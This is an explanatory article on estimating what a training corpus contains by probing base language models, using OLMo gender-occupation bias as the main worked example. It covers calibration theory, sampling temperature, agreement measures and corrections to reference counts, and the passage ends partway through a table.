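# Measuring What Training Data Contains by Probing Base Models

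## What base models are, and why they are used to measure training data

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Developers make a chatbot by training a base model on a very large body of text, the training corpus, and then tuning it to answer questions and follow instructions. Because a base model imitates its corpus, researchers use its output to estimate how common a belief, a stereotype, a fact or a piece of dangerous knowledge is in text they cannot search well or at all.

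Base models are trained to predict the next word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey by Chang and Bergen (2023), gives the example of "preposterous", which becomes "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. After "The engineer picked up" it might give 0.3 to "the", 0.1 to "his" and 0.02 to "her". Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true, fair or typical. Over trillions of tokens, the model's probabilities move towards the proportions in the text.

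Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole passage. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities produces new text. Either method can supply a reading, a number taken from the model and used as evidence about the corpus. For example, to estimate the share of women among engineers in the corpus, a researcher could use the probability of "she" relative to "he" after the words "The engineer said that", or the proportion of women among the engineers in ten thousand sampled stories.

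In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for correct solutions. Afterwards, the balance of "she" and "he" depends partly on the corpus and partly on what the developer wanted answers to look like, and an outsider has no obvious way to separate the two. Researchers therefore prefer base models, but not every developer releases one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model family whose data and code are all public, notes that Alibaba's comparable Qwen 3 32B has no released base version.

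The border between the two stages has also blurred. Olmo 3's base training begins with up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, followed by a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills. More than half of the mid-training tokens are synthetic. About 6 percent are instruction data and another 8 percent are written-out reasoning, which the developers included to prepare the model for post-training. A finished base model of this kind no longer purely imitates the web. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before mid-training is better for measuring the web text, and Olmo 3's are public.

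### Why not simply count?

Outsiders cannot examine the training data of most leading commercial models directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was about 41, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the official template covers the main datasets and the top 10 percent of scraped domain names. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the Irish research group AIAL, reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Even if every provider complied fully, outsiders could not tell from a list of domains how the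 pages on them describe engineers.

Even when a corpus is public, its size makes it hard to study, though this is becoming less of a problem. Software can search trillions of tokens and classify them too. The Olmo 3 developers used small, fast classifiers to sort 9.7 billion web documents by topic and quality. Searching by meaning is harder. A search engine finds strings of characters, and most of what researchers want to know about a corpus does not correspond to any particular string. A classifier gets closer, but somebody has to build one for each question and check its mistakes.

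### Four different shares

"The share of women among engineers" can refer to four different numbers, and much confusion about biased models comes from comparing the wrong pair.

| Where | What the share means | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Women among people who work as engineers | Census or labor survey |
| The collected web text | Women among the engineers whose gender the crawled pages reveal | Search or classifier, run on the crawl |
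| The training mix | The same, with each page weighted by how often it entered training | Search or classifier, run on the final mix |
| The model | Women among the engineers in the model's output | Probabilities or sampled text |

The web differs from the world because people choose what to write about. A newspaper may profile a woman engineer because she is unusual in her firm. The web also includes old books about past workforces and novels about invented ones. A few famous engineers appear on millions of pages, while most engineers never appear.

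Developers filter web pages before training on them, and remove far more than they keep. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult sites, very short pages and pages in languages other than English, which left about 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. After this, a news story about one engineer that a thousand sites had reprinted would count about once.

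The developers then put some repetition back. Within each topic, they ranked pages by a quality score, dropped the lowest, and repeated the highest up to seven times. They also shifted the balance of topics strongly towards science and software, where many engineers appear. The complete pool, including academic papers and code, contained 9.31 trillion tokens. The mix was smaller, at 5.93 trillion, but code tripled from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix.

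Deleting and repeating documents can change the proportions in the example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl holds four company listings for every university page, and that each names one engineer. Women are 20 percent of the engineers on the university pages and 8 percent on the listings, so their share in the crawl is 10.4 percent. If the developer drops half the listings and includes each university page three times, the share in the mix rises to 15.2 percent, although no sentence has changed. The effective training distribution is the mix as training actually used it, with every deletion and repetition. It is the only one of the four that a base model could imitate directly.

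If a model describes the engineer as a woman in 10 percent of its sentences about engineers, in a country where 20 percent of engineers are women according to the census, it may be reproducing the proportion in its training text. It may instead be exaggerating an imbalance in that text, an effect called amplification. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the model's output with the training mix, but not with the census.

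### Beliefs, stereotypes and hazardous knowledge

Researchers have tried to measure three sorts of content in this way, and each resists a word count for its own reasons.

A stereotype is an association between a group and a trait or role. The usual shortcut for measuring one in text is to count co-occurrences, or how often two terms appear in the same sentence or document. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, applies this method to occupations and acknowledges that it counts "he went to the doctor" as a male doctor. Likewise, "she married an engineer" would count as a female engineer. These errors may cancel out over a large corpus, but this isn't guaranteed, because the people who appear alongside engineers in stories are not a random sample.

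Beliefs are harder to count. The sentence "women are not suited to engineering" might be the writer's opinion, a quotation in an article that attacks it, or a line for a villain in a novel. Many people who hold the belief never write it in those words, but express it through jokes or through whom they leave out. The frequency also depends on the denominator. The belief might appear in a tiny share of all documents but a large share of those that take a side, and both figures are legitimate measures of how common it is.

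Hazardous knowledge means information that could help someone cause mass harm, mainly through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Keyword searches are almost useless for finding it, because the name of a dangerous virus appears far more often in hospital leaflets and news reports than in laboratory protocols. The useful details may be spread over many documents that are individually harmless, and recognizing them takes an expert. In the engineering example, counting the word "engineer" would likewise not measure how much engineering a reader could learn from the corpus.

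### Tools for direct counting

Several public tools now make large corpora searchable, and researchers can use their counts to check estimates made by probing a base model. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the broadest of these tools and applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. One part of the tool scans an entire corpus and tallies documents, web domains, toxic language, personal information, and the sentiment of text around demographic terms. For items too numerous to hold in memory, such as every ten-word sequence, it stores compressed fingerprints, so those counts may contain some error. The other part is a search index that returns the number of documents containing a phrase or a combination of phrases, such as "engineer" together with "she". The results show that raw counts can mislead because they include duplicates and formatting.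 More than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile, a widely used open corpus, were duplicates, mostly because its makers had deliberately repeated some sources, and its most common ten-token sequence was a row of dashes.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made exact counting fast. Their engine stores the positions of all tokens in a corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. Every occurrence of a phrase then sits in one unbroken block of the list, and the engine only has to find where the block begins and ends. It covers 5 trillion tokens and typically returns a count in under 20 milliseconds. It also supplies the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison with a model, because two counts make a probability:

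P("she" after "the engineer said that") = count("the engineer said that she") / count("the engineer said that")

Counting phrases in the training data has limited use because long phrases rarely recur. Liu and colleagues took fresh text and looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that appeared anywhere in the Pile, and the median run was six tokens. Longer phrases usually have no matches to count, whereas a language model gives a probability for the next token after any text.

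Two later systems build on this work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44 percent the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes in about 50 days on a single machine. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, so computing time is no longer a decisive reason to avoid counting. Their index works on raw characters, so a query for "said that he" also counts "said that health" unless the query ends in a space. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes a passage a model has produced and finds the parts that appear word for word in the training data.

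*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes a narrower tool, which checks whether a passage is in a corpus but not how often it appears. The tool cuts the corpus into blocks of 50 characters and keeps only a scrambled trace of each. Together, the traces take up about 3 percent of the corpus's original size. The tool wrongly reports a match for roughly one block in a thousand, and it can miss passages shorter than 99 characters because these may not contain a complete block. It could not measure the share of women among engineers, but unlike the other tools, it would let a company publish a record of a secret corpus without publishing the text.

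### The precedent of word embeddings

Researchers measured stereotypes with trained models before large language models existed. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used vectors trained on web text to reproduce a range of known results from the Implicit Association Test, which measures the associations people make between concepts. The vectors also reflected how men and women are actually distributed across careers. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) scored each occupation by comparing its distance from words such as "she" and "female" with its distance from the male equivalents. In vectors trained on Google News,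 the score accounted for about half the variation in women's share of US occupations in 2015 (r² = 0.499). A later review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, points out that "engineer" fell on the male side. Scores from vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990 also correlated with census data, though in the weakest decade r² was only 0.123.

The method earned trust mainly through its consistency. A given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in an occupation whichever decade the text came from, and the pattern held when Garg and colleagues retrained the vectors with a different algorithm. The scores also loosely tracked surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated adjectives as masculine or feminine. But censuses measure the world and surveys measure opinion, so neither shows directly how newspapers and books described engineers. In their 2017 preprint,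 Garg and colleagues entered both public stereotypes and actual employment into one regression, and only the stereotypes still predicted the embedding score. We would expect this result if the scores measure text, since writers pass on stereotypes along with facts, but it is indirect evidence. A direct test needs a searchable corpus and a model trained on it.

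## What next-word training guarantees, and how a reading is calibrated

The reason to expect a model to pass such a test lies in the quantity that training minimizes. Whenever the model predicts a token, the training software computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave "she" a probability of 0.5 and "she" followed, the loss is 0.69. Had it given 0.1, the loss would be 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the corpus:

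L = average over contexts s of [ −Σ c(w | s) · log m(w | s) ]

The context s is the text so far, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The term c(w | s) is the fraction of occurrences of s in the corpus that are followed by w, and m(w | s) is the model's probability for w given s.

Suppose that "the engineer said that" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "she" 200 times and by "he" 800 times. A model that gives "she" a probability q and "he" the rest has an average loss there of −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.545 at q = 0.1, 0.500 at q = 0.2, 0.526 at q = 0.3 and 0.693 at q = 0.5. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.2, the share of "she" in the corpus. Always predicting "he", the more common word, would make the loss infinite, because the model would give "she" a probability of zero.

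The argument extends to any number of tokens, because the loss in a context splits into two parts:

loss at s = H(c) + KL(c ‖ m)

H(c) is the entropy of the corpus's distribution, which doesn't depend on the model. KL(c ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ c · log(c / m). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model and the corpus give every token the same probability. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where the model's distribution equals the corpus's for every context that occurs in the corpus. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states this as a proposition. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses the same identity to draw the usual conclusion that a model's probabilities reflect the frequencies in its training data.

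The proposition applies only to contexts that occur in the corpus, which is a severe restriction. A context is everything that precedes the token, and in the main stage of Olmo 3's training, as Ettinger and colleagues describe it, that can run to 8,192 tokens. Almost every context of that length is unique, so only one token ever follows it. A model at the exact minimum would therefore have memorized its corpus. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, use this hypothetical model for comparison. It reproduces each training passage as often as the passage occurs and gives everything else a probability of zero. It would be useless for taking readings because it could not respond to a new sentence about an engineer. Real models can, because they do not reach the minimum and they apply what they learn from one context to similar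 ones.

### Why a less than perfect model can still be accurate

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give an argument that assumes much less about training. If a model gives 70 percent to its favored answer on a set of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and a large network could easily learn the rule "when at 70 percent, go down a little." Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is free of such mismatches exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They then assume, with partial proofs, that after long training no easily learned adjustment of this type would still reduce the loss.

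More than 650 experiments tested the prediction on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered each question in four sets of mathematics and trivia problems 50 times, and the answers were grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident, which fits the theory, since a model can't correct its probabilities for an answer it has not yet worked out. Short, direct completions therefore look safer than long ones for measuring a corpus.

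This is encouraging, but it concerns correct answers rather than corpus counts, and only on average. Suppose women make up 30 percent of the people in a corpus's sentences about occupations. A model that gave "she" a 30 percent probability after every occupation would be calibrated over the whole set, but we couldn't use its probabilities to tell how often the corpus describes engineers as women.

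### Limited capacity and limited data

A model summarizes each context as a list of numbers, usually far shorter than its vocabulary, and computes the probabilities of all tokens from that list. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best possible model of this kind need only match the corpus in certain weighted averages of the token probabilities. If a model had identical vectors for two words, it would have to give them equal probabilities, whatever the corpus contained. This probably doesn't matter for words as frequent as "she" and "he", but it could for rare names.

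Averaging the loss over the corpus leaves more room for error. Within a single context, Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any probability to √(KL / 2), where KL is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. An excess of 0.02 thus allows an error of at most 10 percentage points. But training minimizes the average loss over all contexts. In the example above, a model that gave "she" 0.5 instead of 0.2 would have an excess loss of 0.193 in sentences about engineers. If such predictions made up one in 100,000, the overall loss would rise by about two millionths, too little for a developer or anyone else judging the model by its overall loss to notice.

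Researchers have observed errors of this kind by testing models against known probabilities. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* reports an experiment that trained new models on text generated by an existing model, so the exact probability of every sequence was available. The new models gave sequences from this artificial language too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sequences became rarer. Some of the missing probability went to ill-formed text. So without a correction, readings of rare content are likely to be too low.

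Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, also controlled the corpus. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent. When one consistent false rule produced all the wrong answers to problems of a type, the correct solution received between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on the size of the model. It fell short partly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. In larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, the split was within a point of even. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent, so the wrong solutions received about nine points less than their share of the corpus. If this carries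 over to ordinary text, a consistent false belief should show up at roughly its true share, while scattered mistakes should look rarer than they are. Krestnikov found one exception, a consistent rule that altered only one step of the solution and received about six points less than its share.

The smallest models gave substantial probability to wrong answers even when the training corpus contained no errors. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answers only 64.1 percent of the probability split between them and a list of wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answers 99.7 percent.

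Krestnikov also shows that results depend heavily on how a researcher scores the output. Researchers often present two completions and record which is more probable, but this exaggerates small differences, because a slight advantage repeated over many pairs becomes a large majority. When the training data contained correct solutions and a consistent false rule in a ratio of 40 to 60, the false solution was more probable in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 20 to 80 it was more probable in 90 percent. Variety of wording also distorts the comparison. Random errors take many forms, each with little probability, so the correct solution won 87.4 percent of its comparisons while holding 59 percent of the probability. Likewise, a belief that people express in twenty ways would lose most comparisons with an equally common belief that has one stock phrase. Researchers can avoid both problems by adding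 up the probabilities of all the wordings they can list.

The listed words rarely account for all the probability. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four existing models after further training on contradictory pairs of facts. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, assigned the two versions average probabilities of 0.434 and 0.414, leaving 0.152 for other words. Dividing 0.434 by the sum of the two probabilities gives 51 percent, the figure to compare with a count.

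Generalization makes up for some of the shortage of data, but it also blurs the measurement. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) tested how strongly models generalize by giving every token an exact twin, which replaced it in half of its occurrences. The model performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 85 percent of the data. If it had learned nothing about a token from its twin, it would have had only half the data for each. Sharing between words that are merely similar is harder to quantify. A reading for "engineer" presumably also partly reflects "technician" and "scientist", and the rarer the occupation, the more its reading is likely to depend on similar words.

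### Repetition, reweighting and late training stages

Even an ideal model would match the effective training distribution, not the files a researcher downloads. The two differ by a factor that is easy to calculate when the developer publishes it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) defines the number of passes through a source as follows:

passes = share of the training mix × total training tokens / tokens in the source

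In one of its mixtures, raising the share of a set of reasoning texts from 7.33 to 10.50 percent meant training on the set 1.43 times instead of once. To get the right reference count, a researcher multiplies the count in each source by the number of passes over that source.

Mid-training complicates this because the order of the text may matter as well as its quantity. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, declines during this stage. Mid-training accounts for less than 2 percent of Olmo 3's total training tokens. The model then trains on long documents for another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size. A small amount of well-chosen text at the end can improve a model noticeably, so its influence is probably larger than its share of tokens, but there is no accepted way to calculate one from the other.

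Exact duplicates have the largest effect. Kandpal and colleagues sampled text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and looked for passages of 100 characters that also appeared in the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in the data came up about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If passages came up in proportion to their frequency, it would have come up only ten times as often. Multiplying probabilities across tokens may explain part of the difference. A hundred characters is about 25 tokens, and if repetition raises the probability of each token from 0.6 to 0.8, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of about 1,300. This affects readings based on a single next word much less than counts of whole passages in sampled text.

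Removing duplicates from the training data helps. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that more than 1 percent of the tokens a model generated without a prompt belonged to copied passages, about ten times the share after duplicates were removed. If duplicates remain, a slogan pasted onto ten thousand pages will look more common than the same opinion expressed by ten thousand people in their own words.

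### Reporting bias

An accurate reading of the corpus may still be a poor guide to the world, because people write down what is unusual or interesting and leave out what everybody knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named this reporting bias and illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.84 million times, "breathed" 0.73 million and "hugged" 0.61 million. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often, or about 2,700 times as often per crash.

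Colors follow the same pattern. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that text is less likely to mention an object's color when the object has one typical color than when it comes in several. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana".

A researcher measuring a corpus wants to capture its reporting bias. A model that completes "banana" with "green" may reflect its training text accurately, and the completion is an error only if someone takes it as a fact about bananas. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared three early models with published statistics on how often people do or undergo various things. All three models were further from these statistics than Google's word counts were, and they overstated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. Shwartz and Choi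 conclude that the models amplify the bias in their corpora, but the word counts did not come from those corpora. One model, BERT, was trained on Wikipedia, which, as they point out, has many biographies of dead people. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore come from differences between the models' training text and the text Google counted.

As models get larger, their answers can instead move closer to the facts about the world. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the usual colors of 521 objects with prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, chose the right color for 64.9 percent of objects after seeing five examples. Choosing the color that most often preceded the object's name in Google's books was right for 36.3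 percent. From the smallest PaLM to the largest, the rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

The large models may have worked out facts that their text seldom states, or they may have responded to the word "most". Counting adjacent pairs of words finds sentences that happen to mention a green banana but misses sentences about most bananas. Under either explanation, the count and the prompt measured different things.

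### How a prompt selects part of the corpus

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences about nurses, 700 from news and 300 from fiction. "She" appears in 60 percent of the news sentences and 90 percent of the fiction sentences, and "he" appears in the rest. Over the whole corpus, the share for "she" is (420 + 270) / 1,000, or 69 percent. But after "The nurse drew the curtain, and in the candlelight", a good model should give "she" about 90 percent, not 69, because the wording is typical of fiction.

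In general, a prompt reweights the genres:

P("she" | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P("she" | genre, prompt)

Most prompts are less clear-cut than the candlelight prompt. If a turn of phrase occurs in one in ten of the fiction sentences and one in a hundred of the news sentences, 30 fiction sentences and 7 news sentences contain it. If the shares of "she" among them are still 90 percent in fiction and 60 percent in news, a model that had learned these proportions would give "she" a probability of 31.2 / 37, or 84 percent. Different prompts can thus produce readings anywhere between 60 and 90 percent without any fault in the model.

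Averaging over prompts is only a partial remedy. An equal average of one news-like and one fiction-like prompt would give 75 percent. To get 69, the researcher would have to weight them 70 to 30, and if the corpus is secret, nobody outside the company knows those weights. But if the question is only about news or only about fiction, this selection is useful, because the researcher can aim the prompt at that part of the corpus.

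Chang and Bergen found in their survey that small changes in wording can alter a model's output considerably, and not all of this sensitivity reflects a change of genre. Wording also determines whether there is anything to measure. In an example from Saunshi and colleagues, the most likely next word after a film review is something like "The", which reveals nothing about the reviewer's opinion, but adding "This movie is" shifts the probability to adjectives. A careful study therefore uses many prompts and reports both the average and the spread of the readings.

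### Sampling temperature

When researchers sample text instead of reading off probabilities, the software's settings affect the result. The most important setting is temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, probability shifts from rare tokens to common ones. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the extreme case. The table shows how temperature affects a word that has only one alternative.

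| True probability | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, a model that had learned the corpus's 70 to 30 split perfectly would produce a split of 77 to 23. Chang and Bergen describe two other sampling settings that cut out rare words altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 90 percent, a word with a probability of 5 percent is never sampled when another word has the remaining 95 percent.

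Raising the temperature above 1 brings out nonsense along with rare content. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and found that a few acceptable tokens had most of the probability, followed by a long tail of acceptable and nonsensical tokens. A higher temperature moved much of the probability to the nonsensical ones. They regard the concentration on a few tokens as a defect, but they measure diversity as if all acceptable answers were equally desirable. Acceptable answers aren't equally common in a corpus, so some of that concentration could accurately reflect the training data.

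The appropriate setting for measuring a corpus is T = 1 with no cutoff. The remaining error comes from chance. If the true rate is 10 percent, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.3 points with 10,000. Probabilities taken directly from the model don't have this error.

Asking a model to state a proportion is a different measurement from sampling its answers. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small post-trained model that a coin lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, then asked for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent, although in other tests it had named the type of distribution and its parameters correctly almost every time. Because the model was post-trained, the gap may be a different size in base models, but the result is a good reason not to treat stated and sampled proportions as interchangeable.

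### Measures of agreement

A researcher who has a reading and a reference count for each of many items, such as the share of women in each of a hundred occupations, can compare the two lists. Studies of base models mostly use four measures for this comparison.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a perfect score means |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (r) | How closely the points fit a straight line, from −1 to 1 | The points lie on some rising line |
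| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, divided by all pairs | Both lists rank the items identically |
| Agreement in direction | Share of items on the same side of a neutral point, such as 50% | Every imbalance points the right way |
| Share within a factor of ten | Share of readings between a tenth of the reference and ten times the reference | No estimate is wildly wrong |

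Four occupations form six pairs. If five pairs are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed, Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Liu, Eisenschlos and their coauthors instead used Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The factor of ten suits quantities that range from a handful of documents to millions, but it is a very weak test for shares between 10 and 90 percent.

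All four measures can be perfect even when every estimate is wrong. Suppose four occupations have reference shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and a model gives readings of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. The correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1, and every reading is on the correct side of 50 percent and well within a factor of ten, although each is half its reference share. Correlation ignores any constant shift or stretch by design, so a high value shows that the readings contain information about the corpus, but not that they are accurate.

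### From a reading to an estimate

A calibration line measures the shift and the stretch, and makes it possible to undo them. It uses the logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns shares between 0 and 1 into numbers without limits and turns 50 percent into zero:

logit(reading) = a + b · logit(reference)

A model with a = 0 and b = 1 reproduces the reference shares exactly. A nonzero a shifts all the readings up or down, and a b above 1 pushes them away from 50 percent, which is one form of amplification. For the four occupations above, the best-fitting line has an a of about −1.0 and a b of about 0.87, which shows the error that the other measures did not show.

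Once researchers have fitted the line on a model with a searchable corpus, they can turn it around:

logit(estimate) = (logit(reading) − a) / b

Suppose that a = −0.3 and b = 1.5 (invented values), and that a model with a secret corpus makes 10 percent of its engineers women. The logit of 0.10 is −2.197. Adding 0.3 and dividing by 1.5 gives −1.265, which corresponds to an estimate of 22 percent. The uncorrected reading of 10 percent is less than half that estimate.

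The estimate also needs a margin of error. If readings typically scatter around the line by 0.5 on the logit scale, the scatter in the estimate is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, and a range of twice that either way runs from 13 to 35 percent. Even with that much scatter, a correlation could be high over occupations that range from 2 to 98 percent, but the figure for any single occupation would be rough.

A line is valid only under the conditions used to fit it. Temperature alone can change it. For a choice between two words, sampling at 0.7 divides every logit by 0.7, so a model that matched its corpus perfectly would show a b of 1.43 and appear to amplify. The prompts and scoring must stay the same too. Applying a line from an open model to a secret one also assumes that the two models err in the same way. Later comparisons with open corpora give some idea of how much a and b vary in practice.

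### Errors in the reference counts

Reference counts also contain errors, and a classifier's are the easiest to correct. They are described by its sensitivity, the share of relevant documents it flags, and its specificity, the share of irrelevant documents it does not flag. Suppose 5 percent of documents express some belief, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It correctly flags 85 percent of the 5 percent, which is 4.25 percent of all documents, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 95 percent, which is 1.90 percent. In total it flags 6.15 percent of documents, and nearly a third of those are mistakes.

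Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and their correction works here:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, (0.0615 − 0.02) / 0.83 gives 5 percent again. Researchers find the two rates by reading a sample of documents themselves and comparing their judgments with the classifier's. The sample has to resemble the corpus, because a classifier that does well on news may do badly on fiction.

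The correction is less reliable for rare content. If the true share is 0.1 percent, the same classifier reports 2.08 percent, about twenty times the true share, and nearly everything it flags is a mistake. The formula still recovers 0.1 percent, but only if the specificity is exactly right. If the true specificity were 97.9 percent and the formula assumed 98, the corrected figure would be 0.22 percent, more than double the true share. Estimating the specificity with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 20,000 irrelevant documents labeled by hand.

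Uncorrected errors in the reference also affect the calibration line. Random errors spread the reference values out and flatten the line, so b is too low and a model that amplifies an imbalance may appear to reproduce it faithfully. Errors that mostly go in one direction change a instead, so a mistake in the count is wrongly attributed to the model.

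## Stereotypes: model output compared with counts in open corpora

The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma. Because Dolma is public, researchers can count how often it pairs women with an occupation and check whether the model does so equally often. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 220 occupations.

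To measure the corpus, they retrieved 100,000 documents for each occupation with the search index from *What's in My Big Data?* and split them into sentences. They looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she", "him" or "husband". A text counted as female if all its gendered words were female, and as male if all were male. They discarded texts with both kinds or neither.

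To measure the model, they gave it 23 sentence openings for each occupation. Some were neutral ("On a typical day, the engineer"), and others described a competent or careless worker. They sampled at temperature 1 with no cutoff, at temperature 0.7, with top-k sampling and with nucleus sampling. They generated 50 continuations for each combination of occupation, opening and setting. They then tested two post-trained versions of the model, using questions instead of openings. They report more than 16 million responses in total, but the design they describe would produce only about three million.

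Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma. Women's share was highest for homemakers, at 84.8 percent. For most occupations, women's share was lower in the corpus than in the US workforce.

Thaler and colleagues summarize such imbalances in one number, which they call stereotypical association:

score = average over occupations of | women's share − 0.5 |

The score runs from 0, if every occupation is evenly split between genders, to 0.5, if every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. A score of 0.25 means the average occupation is split about 75 to 25.

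| Text | Score | Change in women's share compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B, tuned on example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B, also tuned on preferences | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The score's main weakness is that it ignores direction, as the last row shows. The preference-tuned model has the same score as the corpus, even though women are the majority in most occupations in the model's output and men are the majority in most occupations in the corpus.

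The scores for whole sectors need even more care, because a low score for cleaning or healthcare doesn't show that its occupations are balanced. Cleaning scores only 0.02 in Dolma, but one of its four occupations is homemaker, which at 84.8 percent should alone raise the average distance to at least 0.09. The sector scores therefore seem to average the women's shares before taking the distance, so that mostly female and mostly male occupations cancel out.

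### How large the amplification is

Thaler and colleagues describe the correlation between Dolma and the base model as strong, and those for the post-trained models as moderate to low. They call the base model's amplification slight in their introduction and significant in their results. Their sector tables allow a rough estimate of its size. If a sector leans male, women's share in Dolma is 50 percent minus the score, and adding the reported change gives their share in the base model's output. For the few sectors that lean female, the share in Dolma is 50 percent plus the score.

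| Sector | Women's share in Dolma | Women's share in base model output |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 13% | 6% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% |
| Transportation | 20% | 9% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 9% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 21% |
| Education and libraries | 36% | 31% |
| Cleaning | 52% | 55% |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% |

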